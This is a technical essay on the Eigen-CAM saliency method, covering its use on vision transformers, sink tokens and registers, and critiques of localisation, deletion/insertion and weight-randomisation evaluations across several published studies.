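A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches divides a 224×224 image into a 14×14 grid, which gives 196 patch tokens, or 197 tokens with the class token. ResNet-50's last feature map has only 49 locations, so four cells cover 8% of the image in ResNet-50 and 2% in the transformer. The finer grid only helps if each token still mostly describes its own patch.

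### From tokens back to a grid

A base-size vision transformer has 12 blocks and 768 channels per token. Eigen-CAM works on it as follows:

1. Run the image through the encoder once and record the tokens at one layer, as a table of 197 rows and 768 columns.
2. Delete the class token's row, along with the rows of any register tokens (extra tokens that some encoders carry, explained below). This leaves 196 rows.
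3. Centre those rows, compute the SVD and project onto the first direction, as before.
4. Put the 196 scores into a 14×14 grid, row by row from the top left, and finish the map as for a convolutional network.

In the pytorch-grad-cam library, the user supplies the second step as a short function, `reshape_transform`, which also arranges the tokens in a grid before the SVD. Arranging them before or after the SVD gives the same map. pytorch-gradcam's *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* provides these functions for several model families. One of its transformers has 145 tokens, which form a 12×12 grid after the class token is removed. Swin, also a transformer, has no class token to remove.

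Register tokens are easy to forget when reshaping the tokens into a grid. With four registers, the 224×224 example has 201 tokens. A function that deletes only the class token leaves 200, which don't fit a 14×14 grid, so the program stops with an error. That is better than producing a shifted heatmap. The tool in OneDL MMPretrain's *cam visualization* has a setting for the number of extra tokens.

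### The normalisation before the last attention step

For vision transformers, the PyPI page suggests the layer `model.blocks[-1].norm1`, the normalisation at the start of the last block. This layer is suggested because of Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient of a class score. After the last attention step, patch tokens can no longer affect the class token, so the gradient with respect to them is zero. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows final-layer maps that are nearly blank for this reason. Eigen-CAM uses no gradients, so it would produce a map from the final output too, but people tend to keep the library's default.

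That default changes what the map measures. Layer normalisation treats each token $x$ separately:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{s} + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's own channels, and each channel has its own learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Before scaling by $\gamma$ and shifting by $\beta$, every token has the same length, $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$ in the base-size model. Most differences in size are therefore gone at this layer, and a patch is bright mainly because its features point in a particular direction, whereas in ResNet-50 a location can be bright because its features are large.

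The normalised channels of a token also average zero before $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are applied, so many of them are negative. The uncentred map therefore lacks the natural sign that it gets from ResNet-50's non-negative features.

In the last of 12 blocks, the tokens reaching this layer have already been through eleven rounds of attention. Wall and colleagues describe the layer as coming before attention combines information across patches, which is true only within the block.

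They also count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for one image and one base-size transformer, depending on the block, the place within the block and the weighting. Eigen-CAM has fewer options because it needs no gradient weights. But at least four places in each of the 12 blocks hold a full feature vector for every token, which gives at least 48 maps before any choice of centring or sign. Of the 175 papers Wall and colleagues audited, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks when they applied Grad-CAM or a relative to a transformer. An Eigen-CAM map is no more reproducible than the maps in those papers if its caption doesn't name the layer.

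### How local is a token?

Eshghi and colleagues call the switch from feature maps to tokens "not cosmetic", because attention lacks the built-in locality of convolution. A single attention step can bring information from one corner of the image into a token at the opposite corner. Each grid cell shows the score of the token that started from that patch, but by the last block that token may contain information from other patches.

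There is some evidence that output tokens retain information about their patches' positions in DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on images without labels. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model to predict a patch's position from its output token. For ordinary tokens, the model predicted the exact position 41.7% of the time and was off by 0.79 grid steps on average, so it is reasonable to put those tokens back in a grid. The result is weaker evidence that the tokens still describe their patches' content, because the network adds position codes to the tokens at the start, and the linear model could predict position from those codes alone if they survived.

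The missing class token is a bigger problem when the map is meant to explain a prediction. *Deep Learning Analysis of Prenatal Ultrasound for Identification of Ventriculomegaly* (2025) applies Eigen-CAM to a transformer that detects enlarged fluid spaces in the fetal brain, and describes the map as highlighting the regions that "most strongly influence its classification decisions". But Eigen-CAM's calculation includes neither the class token nor the classification head, so replacing the head with one that gave every scan the same diagnosis would not change the map.

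Some heads use patch tokens instead of the class token. Swin averages its patch tokens, and some robot controllers take all of them as input. For these models, Eigen-CAM at least starts from the features the head receives, provided the user picks the encoder's output layer.

### Sink tokens and registers

Darcet and colleagues investigated why DINOv2 did badly with LOST, which uses an encoder's features to find objects without labels. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm (length) below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These outliers were roughly ten times as long as ordinary tokens. They occurred at patches that closely resembled their neighbours, often in plain background.

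The outliers held little information about their own patches. The linear model found their exact position only 22.8% of the time. But when Darcet and colleagues trained a classifier to identify aircraft from a single token, it was right 79.1% of the time with an outlier and 17.1% with an ordinary token. They concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. Later papers often call these tokens sinks because they tend to draw a large share of attention.

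The remedy was to add registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch and that the network discards at the end. In encoders trained this way, all the tokens with very large norms were registers, so the patch tokens no longer had outliers. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, and four added less than 2% to the computation. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, LOST's success rate rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 but fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%, with OpenCLIP, an encoder that learned from captions.

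Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on more models and also found outliers in small versions of other encoders, so using a small model doesn't guarantee a clean map. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to particular neurons and removes them without retraining by editing those neurons' activations.

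The content of sinks is less settled. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) treats them as structured computation that an image generator can use. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) found mostly background and texture in the outlier tokens of DINOv2's small model, and higher-level concepts in the registers. Removing the five most active outlier features lowered the similarity between the original and altered representations by only 0.31%.

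This seems to conflict with the aircraft result, but the two groups may have studied different things. Varma and colleagues defined outliers as the longest 2.37% of tokens, and a fixed percentage always selects some tokens. Darcet and colleagues found no outliers in some sizes of DINOv2, including the small model, so the tokens selected from that model may just be the longest in an ordinary distribution.

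### Two patches that take over a map

A small calculation shows how sinks can affect Eigen-CAM. Suppose an object covers 40 patches of a 14×14 grid and plain background covers the rest. The encoder has two channels, and object tokens are (1, 0) while background tokens are (−1, 0), all of length 1. Two of the background patches then become sinks with the token (0, 10), which matches the tenfold ratio in DINOv2.

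After centring, the table of squared totals and overlaps is

$$A_c^{\top}A_c \approx \begin{pmatrix} 127.7 & 11.6 \\ 11.6 & 198.0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first direction is about (0.16, 0.99), so the second channel dominates it even though that channel is active at only two of 196 patches. Along this direction, the sinks score 9.86, the object 0.15 and the other background patches −0.17. After clipping and rescaling, the heatmap shows two bright squares on empty background, and the object is almost invisible.

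| Sink tokens | Brightness of sinks | Brightness of object | Brightness of other background |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 | 0 |
| One, length 10 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Two, length 10 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Two, length 1 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0 |

With a single sink, the first direction still mostly separates object from background. The sink is still the brightest patch because its value in the second channel is 10, so even a small weight on that channel gives it a large score. With two sinks and the opposite sign, the ordinary background would be fully bright, while the object and the sinks would be dark.

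The example assumes that the sinks point in the same direction. If they pointed in many different directions, no single component could capture them all. A shared direction is plausible, since *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* describes large values that occur in a small subset of channels and concentrate on the outlier tokens.

The last row of the table shows roughly what layer normalisation does. Once the sinks are as long as the other tokens, the object is the brightest region again. The learned scales $\gamma$ can restore some of the difference, so the library's usual layer protects well against the problem but may not always prevent it. The risk is greatest for maps from a block's raw output. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured their outliers before the final normalisation, as Darcet and colleagues had. Anyone who uses raw output can plot the token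 norms beside the heatmap to check whether the bright patches are just the longest tokens.

### Attention maps

An attention map usually shows how much the class token draws on each patch in the last block, averaged over the block's attention heads (parallel attention calculations, unrelated to the head that produces a class). The weight for patch $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})},$$

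where the network computes the query $q$ from the class token and the key $k_i$ from patch token $i$, and $d$ is their number of channels. The weights are positive and add up to one over all the tokens, so an attention map has no sign ambiguity. It describes how the network routes information to the class token. Eigen-CAM describes how the patch features differ from one another, and would give a map even if the class token ignored every patch.

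A sink can appear in an encoder's attention map but not in its Eigen-CAM map, or the reverse, so a clean map of one kind doesn't rule out sinks in the other. Baxevanakis and colleagues, for example, found a bright artefact in the attention map of DINOv2's large model at a token with an ordinary norm. They suggest the name "high-attention token".

High attention to a patch doesn't imply that the patch has much influence either. Each patch contributes its attention weight times a third vector, the value, which can be close to zero. In OpenCLIP, Darcet and colleagues saw the outliers in the keys and queries but not in the values. Bousselham (2025) reports in *LeGrad* that register tokens often receive high attention while the corresponding gradients stay close to zero.

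Attention rollout tries to trace information through the whole network. It averages each block's attention matrix with an identity matrix, which represents the part of each token that the block leaves unchanged, and multiplies the results from the first block to the last. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks. They found that attention rollout's maps were stable but located objects poorly, and that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably hold on transformers. Eigen-CAM wasn't among the 13, but the result is a reason not to assume that its performance on convolutional networks carries over.

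### The colour pictures of DINOv2

Many people know DINOv2 from pictures in which, say, the heads of several dogs are all one colour and their legs another. These also come from principal components. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) sets out the recipe:

1. Choose several images of the same class and pool their patch tokens.
2. Compute the first component of the pooled tokens and use its scores to discard background patches.
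3. Run a second analysis on the remaining patches and take its first three components.
4. Show the three scores of each patch as red, green and blue.

Eigen-CAM uses only the first principal component of a single image's features. It can separate an object from its surroundings, but parts of the object that differ along the second or third component may get the same brightness. Pooling features from several images gives them all the same component directions, so their colours can be compared across images. Brightness can't be compared between two Eigen-CAM maps in this way because each map's component is computed separately.

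The recipe uses the first component to find the foreground, which is what people usually use an Eigen-CAM map for. Someone still has to decide which end of the component is the object. The colours show differences between features but don't rank them, so a red patch is no more important than a green one.

### Three encoders, three kinds of picture

Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, put such pictures side by side to compare encoders for robots. Their own encoder, CAIP, learned to match images and written instructions with hand movements, mostly from 32,041 hours of first-person video. They compared it with DINOv2 and with SigLIP, which learned from images and captions. For each encoder they used what they call its "native query mechanism":

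| Encoder | What the picture shows | Further processing |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | Attention from one learned query to the patches | Rescale each attention head, then average |
| DINOv2 | First three components of one image's final patch tokens, as colours | Rescale by percentiles; fade the background with the first component |
| CAIP | Attention from the words of the instruction to the patches | Take the maximum over attention heads and words, clip at the 50th and 98th percentiles, apply gamma correction |

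Sharma and colleagues report that SigLIP's attention often falls on a few high-norm patches in the background, which they link to sink tokens. They say DINOv2 gives "clean semantic segmentations" but doesn't reliably pick out the region that matters for the task. They conclude that only CAIP consistently highlights the hands and the object in use.

The pictures can't be used to rank the encoders, because the differences between them come partly from how Sharma and colleagues drew them. DINOv2 received no instruction, and the colours in its picture don't represent importance, so the picture couldn't show which regions matter for the task. For CAIP, Sharma and colleagues clipped the values at the 50th percentile, which sets at least half of the patches to the lowest value and makes any map look more focused. They list no such step for SigLIP. CAIP did receive an instruction, but its maps for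 different words were nearly identical, so the wording had little effect on them.

The robot controller also doesn't use the attention shown in these pictures. It reads the patch tokens directly, so it doesn't use the learned query that produced SigLIP's scattered map. Of the three pictures, only DINOv2's comes from patch tokens.

The heatmaps are a poor guide to how well the encoders did in the robot trials. SigLIP's and DINOv2's heatmaps look completely different, but their average success rates over six tasks were 42.36% and 42.01%. With 12 trials per task, that gap equals a quarter of one trial. The two encoders differed much more on individual tasks. SigLIP did better at dispensing soap (83.33% against 50.00%), and DINOv2 did better at picking fruit (52.08% against 37.50%). CAIP reached 76.04%, which is strong evidence for the encoder, but that evidence comes from the trials rather than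 the heatmaps.

A fairer comparison would use one method throughout, for example Eigen-CAM at the same normalisation layer. The best network to compare with CAIP would be the one it was initialised from, a mid-sized version of SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP. Sharma and colleagues showed no maps for SigLIP 2, and they tested a larger version of it on the robot. CAIP and its starting network have almost the same image encoder, so differences between their maps would come mainly from CAIP's further training. Each map would still depend on its own encoder's first component, which might capture different things in the two encoders.

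## Locating objects and explaining predictions

A heatmap can correctly show where an object is and still mislead about what the network used, so researchers measure two properties. Localisation is how well the map's bright region matches a person's outline of the object. Faithfulness is how well the map's scores match each region's effect on the network's output.

Suppose a classifier recognises boats mainly by the water around them, and gives one photograph a "boat" score of 0.90. Painting over the boat lowers the score to 0.88, while painting over the water lowers it to 0.20. A heatmap that covers the water is faithful to the classifier but would fail a localisation test, while an unfaithful heatmap that covers exactly the boat would get a perfect localisation score.

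Real maps can also be better at locating objects than at explaining predictions. Score-CAM weights each channel by the class score the network gives when that channel masks the image. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) found that Score-CAM's maps overlapped the outlines of birds better than those of any other method it tested. But they did worse than the paper's own method on deletion, a faithfulness test where lower is better, scoring 0.426 against 0.164.

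A faithful map could also get a poor localisation score, but this is harder to confirm. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest it as a reason for the gap in lift between their two similarly sized types of brain tumour, though they didn't test this explanation. For glioma, the type with the lower lift, the classifier may rely on surrounding swelling, which lies outside the outline that doctors drew.

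### The ImageNet test of 2020

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin's main evidence for Eigen-CAM is about localisation. They used the 50,000 validation photographs of the ImageNet challenge and drew boxes from thresholded maps, as described earlier. The usual measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one box covers}}.$$

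*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) defines an answer as correct only if it names the right class and its box has an IoU above 0.5 with an object of that class. The table gives percentage error rates for five networks, so lower is better.

| Network | Eigen-CAM | Grad-CAM | Best rival | Eigen-CAM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 53.02 | 71.16 | 65.17 (Backprop) | 12.15 |
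| GoogLeNet | 46.28 | 74.26 | 57.53 (CNN Fixations) | 11.25 |
| VGG-16 | 47.67 | 56.51 | 55.22 (CNN Fixations) | 7.55 |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.07 | 75.29 | 55.37 (CAM) | 0.30 |
| ResNet-101 | 55.26 | 64.84 | 48.34 (CAM) | −6.92 |

Backprop maps the gradients of the class score with respect to the pixels, and CAM is the original class activation map. Eigen-CAM has the lowest error on four networks, though its lead on DenseNet-121 is negligible. On ResNet-101, its error is clearly higher than CAM's and slightly higher than that of CNN Fixations (54.31).

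The paper's text presents Eigen-CAM more favourably than its table does. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin report an improvement of 2.7% on DenseNet-121, but the table shows a lead of 0.30 points over CAM and 1.65 over CNN Fixations, and no other method differs from Eigen-CAM by 2.7. They don't discuss the ResNet-101 result, where another method does better, and they write in the introduction that Eigen-CAM performs better than all previously reported methods.

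### Different rules for different methods

The larger problem is that Eigen-CAM and its rivals were scored under different rules. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin copied most of the rival figures from *CNN Fixations* (2017). *CNN Fixations* counted all 50,000 photographs and required both a correct label and an IoU of at least 0.5, so every misclassified photograph was a localisation error, however good the box was. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin wrote instead that earlier methods computed IoU for correct predictions only, which would suggest an advantage for the rivals, since correctly classified photographs are probably easier.

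Eigen-CAM doesn't predict a label, so Bany Muhammad and Yeasin apparently scored its boxes on overlap alone. Grad-CAM's localisation error of 56.51% on VGG-16 also counts every photograph the network mislabelled, which Selvaraju and colleagues report as 30.38% of the total. We can estimate the effect of this difference by excluding those photographs. The network labelled 69.62% of all photographs correctly, and 43.49% had both a correct label and a good box, so Grad-CAM's boxes failed on only 37.5% of the correctly labelled photographs.

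This 37.5% isn't directly comparable with Eigen-CAM's 47.67% either, because Eigen-CAM's figure includes the misclassified photographs. Eigen-CAM's boxes were good on 52.33% of all photographs. If the methods were scored on overlap alone, Grad-CAM would match that with good boxes on 29% of the misclassified photographs, and CNN Fixations would need about 25%. Grad-CAM and CNN Fixations both succeeded on more than 60% of the correctly labelled photographs, so they could plausibly reach these rates even if misclassified photographs are harder. Eigen-CAM's lead on VGG-16 may therefore come entirely from the scoring rule.

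The results on the other networks fit this explanation. Eigen-CAM's lead is largest on AlexNet, the least accurate classifier of the five, where the label requirement hurts the competing methods most. The lead shrinks as the classifiers get more accurate, and Eigen-CAM falls behind on ResNet-101, the most accurate.

The table also shows an unexpectedly large gap between CAM and Grad-CAM. GoogLeNet, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101 all end the same way as ResNet-50, so the two methods should give nearly the same last-layer heatmap. Yet their error rates differ by 14 points on GoogLeNet, 17 on ResNet-101 and 20 on DenseNet-121. These gaps are larger than Eigen-CAM's best lead, and they must come mostly from how the boxes were made, such as the choice of layer, the treatment of negative values or the threshold.

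*CNN Fixations* took the thresholds for CAM and Grad-CAM from their original papers, but tuned the thresholds for other methods on held-out images. One of those methods was c-MWP, which traces a class's score back through the network. *CNN Fixations* reported an error of 64.18% for c-MWP on VGG-16, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues had measured 70.92%. The difference of 6.74 points is nearly as large as Eigen-CAM's lead on VGG-16.

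### How a threshold makes a hit

A small example shows why thresholds matter so much. Suppose an object covers the middle 3×3 cells of a 7×7 map. The map's score is 1 in the centre cell, 0.5 in the eight cells around it, 0.1 in the next ring and 0 at the edge. A threshold at 5% of the maximum keeps a 5×5 square, whose IoU with the object is 9/25, or 0.36, which counts as a miss. A threshold at 15% keeps exactly the object, for an IoU of 1. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin used a range of thresholds that includes both values, and they don't explain how they chose one for each network.

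Choosing a threshold using annotated boxes is a form of training on them. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) calls this implicit full supervision and found it in several papers on localisation without box labels. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) adds that the best threshold depends on the network and the dataset, so tuning it on annotated boxes overstates how well a method would do without them.

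Most of an apparent advance in localisation can disappear when methods are tested under the same protocol. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) gave each method the same small set of annotated images for tuning. The five most recent methods then showed no major improvement over CAM, and none did as well as a localiser trained on the annotated images. Eigen-CAM wasn't part of that comparison, but its 2020 results have the weaknesses that Choe and colleagues set out to remove.

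A box around the whole image would have been a useful baseline. Its IoU equals the fraction of the image that the object's box covers, so it counts as a hit whenever the object's box covers more than half the image. Without this baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the 52.33% success rate on VGG-16 required a heatmap.

### Localisation results from 2026

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared ten methods under the same rules, and Eigen-CAM did much worse than it had in 2020. One of their measures was the pointing game, which checks whether the brightest point of a map is inside the target. On PASCAL VOC photographs, Eigen-CAM succeeded 55.5% of the time and Grad-CAM 89.0%. The targets covered 44.4% of the image on average, so a point placed at random would have succeeded about 44% of the time. Eigen-CAM's median lift was 1.02, almost the same as a uniform map's.

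The share of brightness inside the target ranged from 13.4% to 85.6% for the middle half of Eigen-CAM's maps, and from 48.2% to 85.2% for the middle half of Grad-CAM's. Eigen-CAM's better maps were therefore about as good as Grad-CAM's better maps, but its worse maps were far worse. Uncorrected signs would produce this pattern.

On brain scans, Eigen-CAM's brightest point was inside the tumour 12.2% of the time. Tumours covered 3.3% of the image on average, so this is well above chance, yet the median lift on the same scans was below 1. A mixture of good and reversed maps could also explain why these two results differ.

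The test also puts Eigen-CAM at a disadvantage on photographs with several objects, because only boxes of the predicted class count as targets. If a photograph shows a person on a horse and the classifier predicts "horse", an Eigen-CAM map that highlights the person loses points. This penalty is fair if the map is meant to explain the prediction, but less fair if it is only meant to show which objects stand out in the features.

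### Adversarial noise

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin also used Eigen-CAM to study adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. They made such images for VGG-16 with DeepFool, and show two of them. Eigen-CAM's maps were almost identical before and after the change, while the maps from Grad-CAM and CNN Fixations changed. They inferred that adversarial noise affects the dense layers, which classify, more than the convolutional layers, which extract features.

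The inference has a gap. The dense layers' weights are fixed, so the same features always produce the same label. If the label changed, the features must have changed too. The dense layers may amplify a small difference, but that difference must already be in the encoder's output.

Eigen-CAM can miss such a difference completely. Suppose an encoder has three channels that respond, in order, to animals in general, cats and dogs. The features are (10, 1, 0) at the one location with an animal and zero everywhere else. The head subtracts the dog channel from the cat channel and answers "cat" if the result is positive. Adversarial noise then changes the animal's features to (10, 0, 1).

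The head now predicts "dog". But both feature vectors have a length of 10.05, and in both cases the first direction points from the background to the animal, so the Eigen-CAM map is exactly the same before and after the noise. The noise changed the encoder's features by 14% of their length, and the head's new prediction follows correctly from those changed features.

Grad-CAM's changed maps don't support the inference either. If Grad-CAM is computed for the predicted class, the map can change simply because a new prediction means a different class score. Selvaraju and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as robust to adversarial images. A fair comparison would compute Grad-CAM for the same class before and after the attack.

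Measuring the features themselves gives more direct evidence, but the results are mixed. Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, compared the features of original and attacked images layer by layer, using five networks, three gradient-based attacks and 1,000 images per measurement. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of features stayed small in the convolutional layers and jumped in the final dense layer, which favours Bany Muhammad and Yeasin's view.

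However, Yoon and colleagues divided each distance by the number of values in the layer, which may exaggerate the jump. If every value changes by the same amount, the Euclidean distance grows only with the square root of the number of values. After the division, a layer with 100 values gets a score ten times higher than a layer with 10,000. They also measured cosine distance, which compares directions and doesn't depend on layer size in this way. It grew steadily through the convolutional layers of three networks and fluctuated in the other two, so the noise did change the direction of the features in the encoder.

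Two studies of defences against adversarial noise found visible damage in the convolutional layers. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) shows feature maps of attacked images with strong responses in irrelevant regions, and describes the disturbance as growing from layer to layer. *RAIN* (2020) reports extra highlighted pixels in the last convolutional layer, the layer Eigen-CAM used. Both studies rely partly on selected pictures, as Bany Muhammad and Yeasin did, but their evidence is enough to reject the idea that convolutional features generally survive an attack intact.

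A stable map can also be a poor explanation. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), one network's Grad-CAM maps were very stable under small changes to the image but did poorly on faithfulness tests. This may be because they kept highlighting the same irrelevant region.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test measures a heatmap's faithfulness by removing pixels from the image, starting with those brightest in the heatmap, and recording the class score after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall quickly. The usual summary is the area under the score curve, so lower is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred or empty image and restores the brightest pixels first. The score should then rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

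Suppose we divide an image into four regions and remove them one by one, in the order a heatmap ranks them. If the class score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the area under the score curve is 0.26. If another map's order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0, the area is 0.64. The scores start and end at the same values in both cases, but the first area is smaller because the first map ranked an important region at the top.

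Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran both tests on 180 brain scans and 180 photographs. The table shows the average areas for four of their ten methods. HiResCAM multiplies gradients and features separately at each location, and XGrad-CAM is a variant of Grad-CAM with different channel weights.

| Method | Deletion, scans | Insertion, scans | Deletion, photographs | Insertion, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
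| HiResCAM | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Eigen-CAM had the worst score of all ten methods in three of the four columns, and only XGrad-CAM did worse in the other. This is good evidence against using uncorrected Eigen-CAM maps to explain a classifier's predictions. It is weaker evidence about Eigen-CAM in general, because the sign problem also lowers these scores. When a map has the wrong sign, the test removes the background first. The comparison also lacks a random-order baseline, so we can't tell whether Eigen-CAM's removal order was better than chance.

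Part of the gap probably arises because Grad-CAM receives the class whose score the test records, while Eigen-CAM receives no class. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the effect of removing class information, using a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They made Grad-CAM class-agnostic by averaging its maps over the three classes, with absolute gradients. Its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 of a random order. A plain attention map, which is also class-agnostic, scored 0.407.

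The study didn't test Eigen-CAM, and its classifier was right on only 57% of test scans. But the result suggests comparing Eigen-CAM with other class-agnostic maps before attributing its low scores to the principal component.

### What replaces a deleted pixel

A deletion test, in which lower scores are better, has to put something in place of the pixels it removes. If that is a black square, the network may react to the square as well as to the missing content. Poolpol and colleagues compared four replacements. Three filled the removed patches with black, white or the scan's minimum intensity. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patches from the transformer's attention calculation, so they contributed nothing to the prediction.

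| Order of removal | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |

Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients, ranked first when patches were replaced with black. Grad-CAM ranked first with white and minimum-intensity patches, and the two methods tied under attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends on how patches are replaced. However, the differences between the two methods are small and their confidence intervals overlap, so the change in first place could be due to chance.

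The comparison with a random order is more convincing. With black patches, the best method beat random removal by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random removal by 0.176. Someone who tested only with black patches could conclude that none of these heatmaps was much better than a random order.

Attention masking works only on transformers, so in practice convolutional networks need an imperfect replacement for the removed pixels, such as blurring, a constant value or the image's average colour. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues distrust deletion on brain scans because a scan with missing patches is unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

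In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) found that insertion is also biased, tending to favour broad maps. The method with the best insertion scores in their study did not have the best deletion scores. Reporting both tests alongside results for a random order shows such disagreements.

### Randomising the weights

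Deletion and insertion test a heatmap by changing the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed changing the network instead. They replaced its trained weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working backward, and compared the new heatmaps with the original. If a heatmap stays the same, it can't depend on what the replaced layers had learned.

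Guided backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, failed the test. Its maps barely changed even when all the network's weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training. People had found the maps convincing because edges outline objects. Grad-CAM passed because its maps did change.

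Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran this test on 60 brain scans with five sets of random weights. They measured similarity with the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the scores in two maps. They ignored its sign, so a value of 1 means the orders are either identical or exactly reversed. Each column below includes all the weights randomised in the previous column, plus additional ones.

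| Method | Head only | Down to block 6 | Down to block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues treat the first column as decisive and conclude that Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM maps depend mainly on the image's structure and little on what the model learned. They compare both methods to edge detectors.

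This conclusion doesn't follow for Eigen-CAM. Its calculation doesn't include the head, so randomising the head can't change the map, and the correlation has to be 1.000 for every image and network.

By contrast, LayerCAM's 0.920 is informative. LayerCAM uses gradients of the class score, which pass through the head, so its maps could have changed a great deal, but they hardly changed.

Defenders of Eigen-CAM can say that the method is meant to be independent of the head, since someone inspecting an encoder doesn't want the map to change with whatever head is attached. Adebayo and colleagues would accept this argument in principle, because they reject a method only when its invariance conflicts with the task. Insensitivity to the head doesn't interfere with inspecting an encoder, but it makes the method unsuitable for explaining a classification.

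People use Eigen-CAM to explain predictions as well as to locate objects, although Omae and Takahashi (2025), in *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers*, state that it doesn't reflect contributions to the class prediction. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin present its maps as visual explanations. In one of their examples, VGG-16 gave a photograph probabilities of 0.543 for "dogsled" and 0.133 for "collie", and they write that Eigen-CAM successfully localised features for a collie. The map may well be bright over the dog, but it would be identical if the classification head had been certain of "dogsled", so the label "collie" comes from the viewer.

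### Randomising the encoder

Randomising the encoder is the relevant test of a claim about it, and the second and third columns of the table show the results. Eigen-CAM's correlation fell to 0.539 when the random weights reached block 6, and to 0.387 when they reached block 3. Its maps therefore depend substantially on what the encoder learned, although the first column seemed to imply the opposite.

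It is less clear how far below 1 the correlation should fall. When the sign is ignored, even unrelated maps have an average correlation above zero. For the 64 cells of this network's last grid, that average would be about 0.10 if the cells were independent, and higher for smooth maps. Grad-CAM's correlation fell only to 0.302 at the last stage, and the results for both methods varied by about 0.09 between sets of random weights, so the experiment can't distinguish Eigen-CAM from Grad-CAM at that depth. At block 6, Eigen-CAM's average was higher, but its standard deviation was 0.217.

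Some similarity between the maps before and after randomisation should remain in any case. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones working. If those lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, the random layers above them receive little signal from it either. In networks with shortcut connections, such as ResNet-34, randomising one layer can leave even the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should stay similar too.

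The number of layers randomised can also reverse the conclusion of a randomisation test. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, on photographs of apple leaves. The correlation with the original maps was 0.75 after randomising the classifier and 0.81 after randomising the last feature block as well. It fell to 0.32 when the randomisation included the blocks below. Randomising only the classifier and last feature block would have suggested that SmoothGrad's maps did not depend on the network at all.

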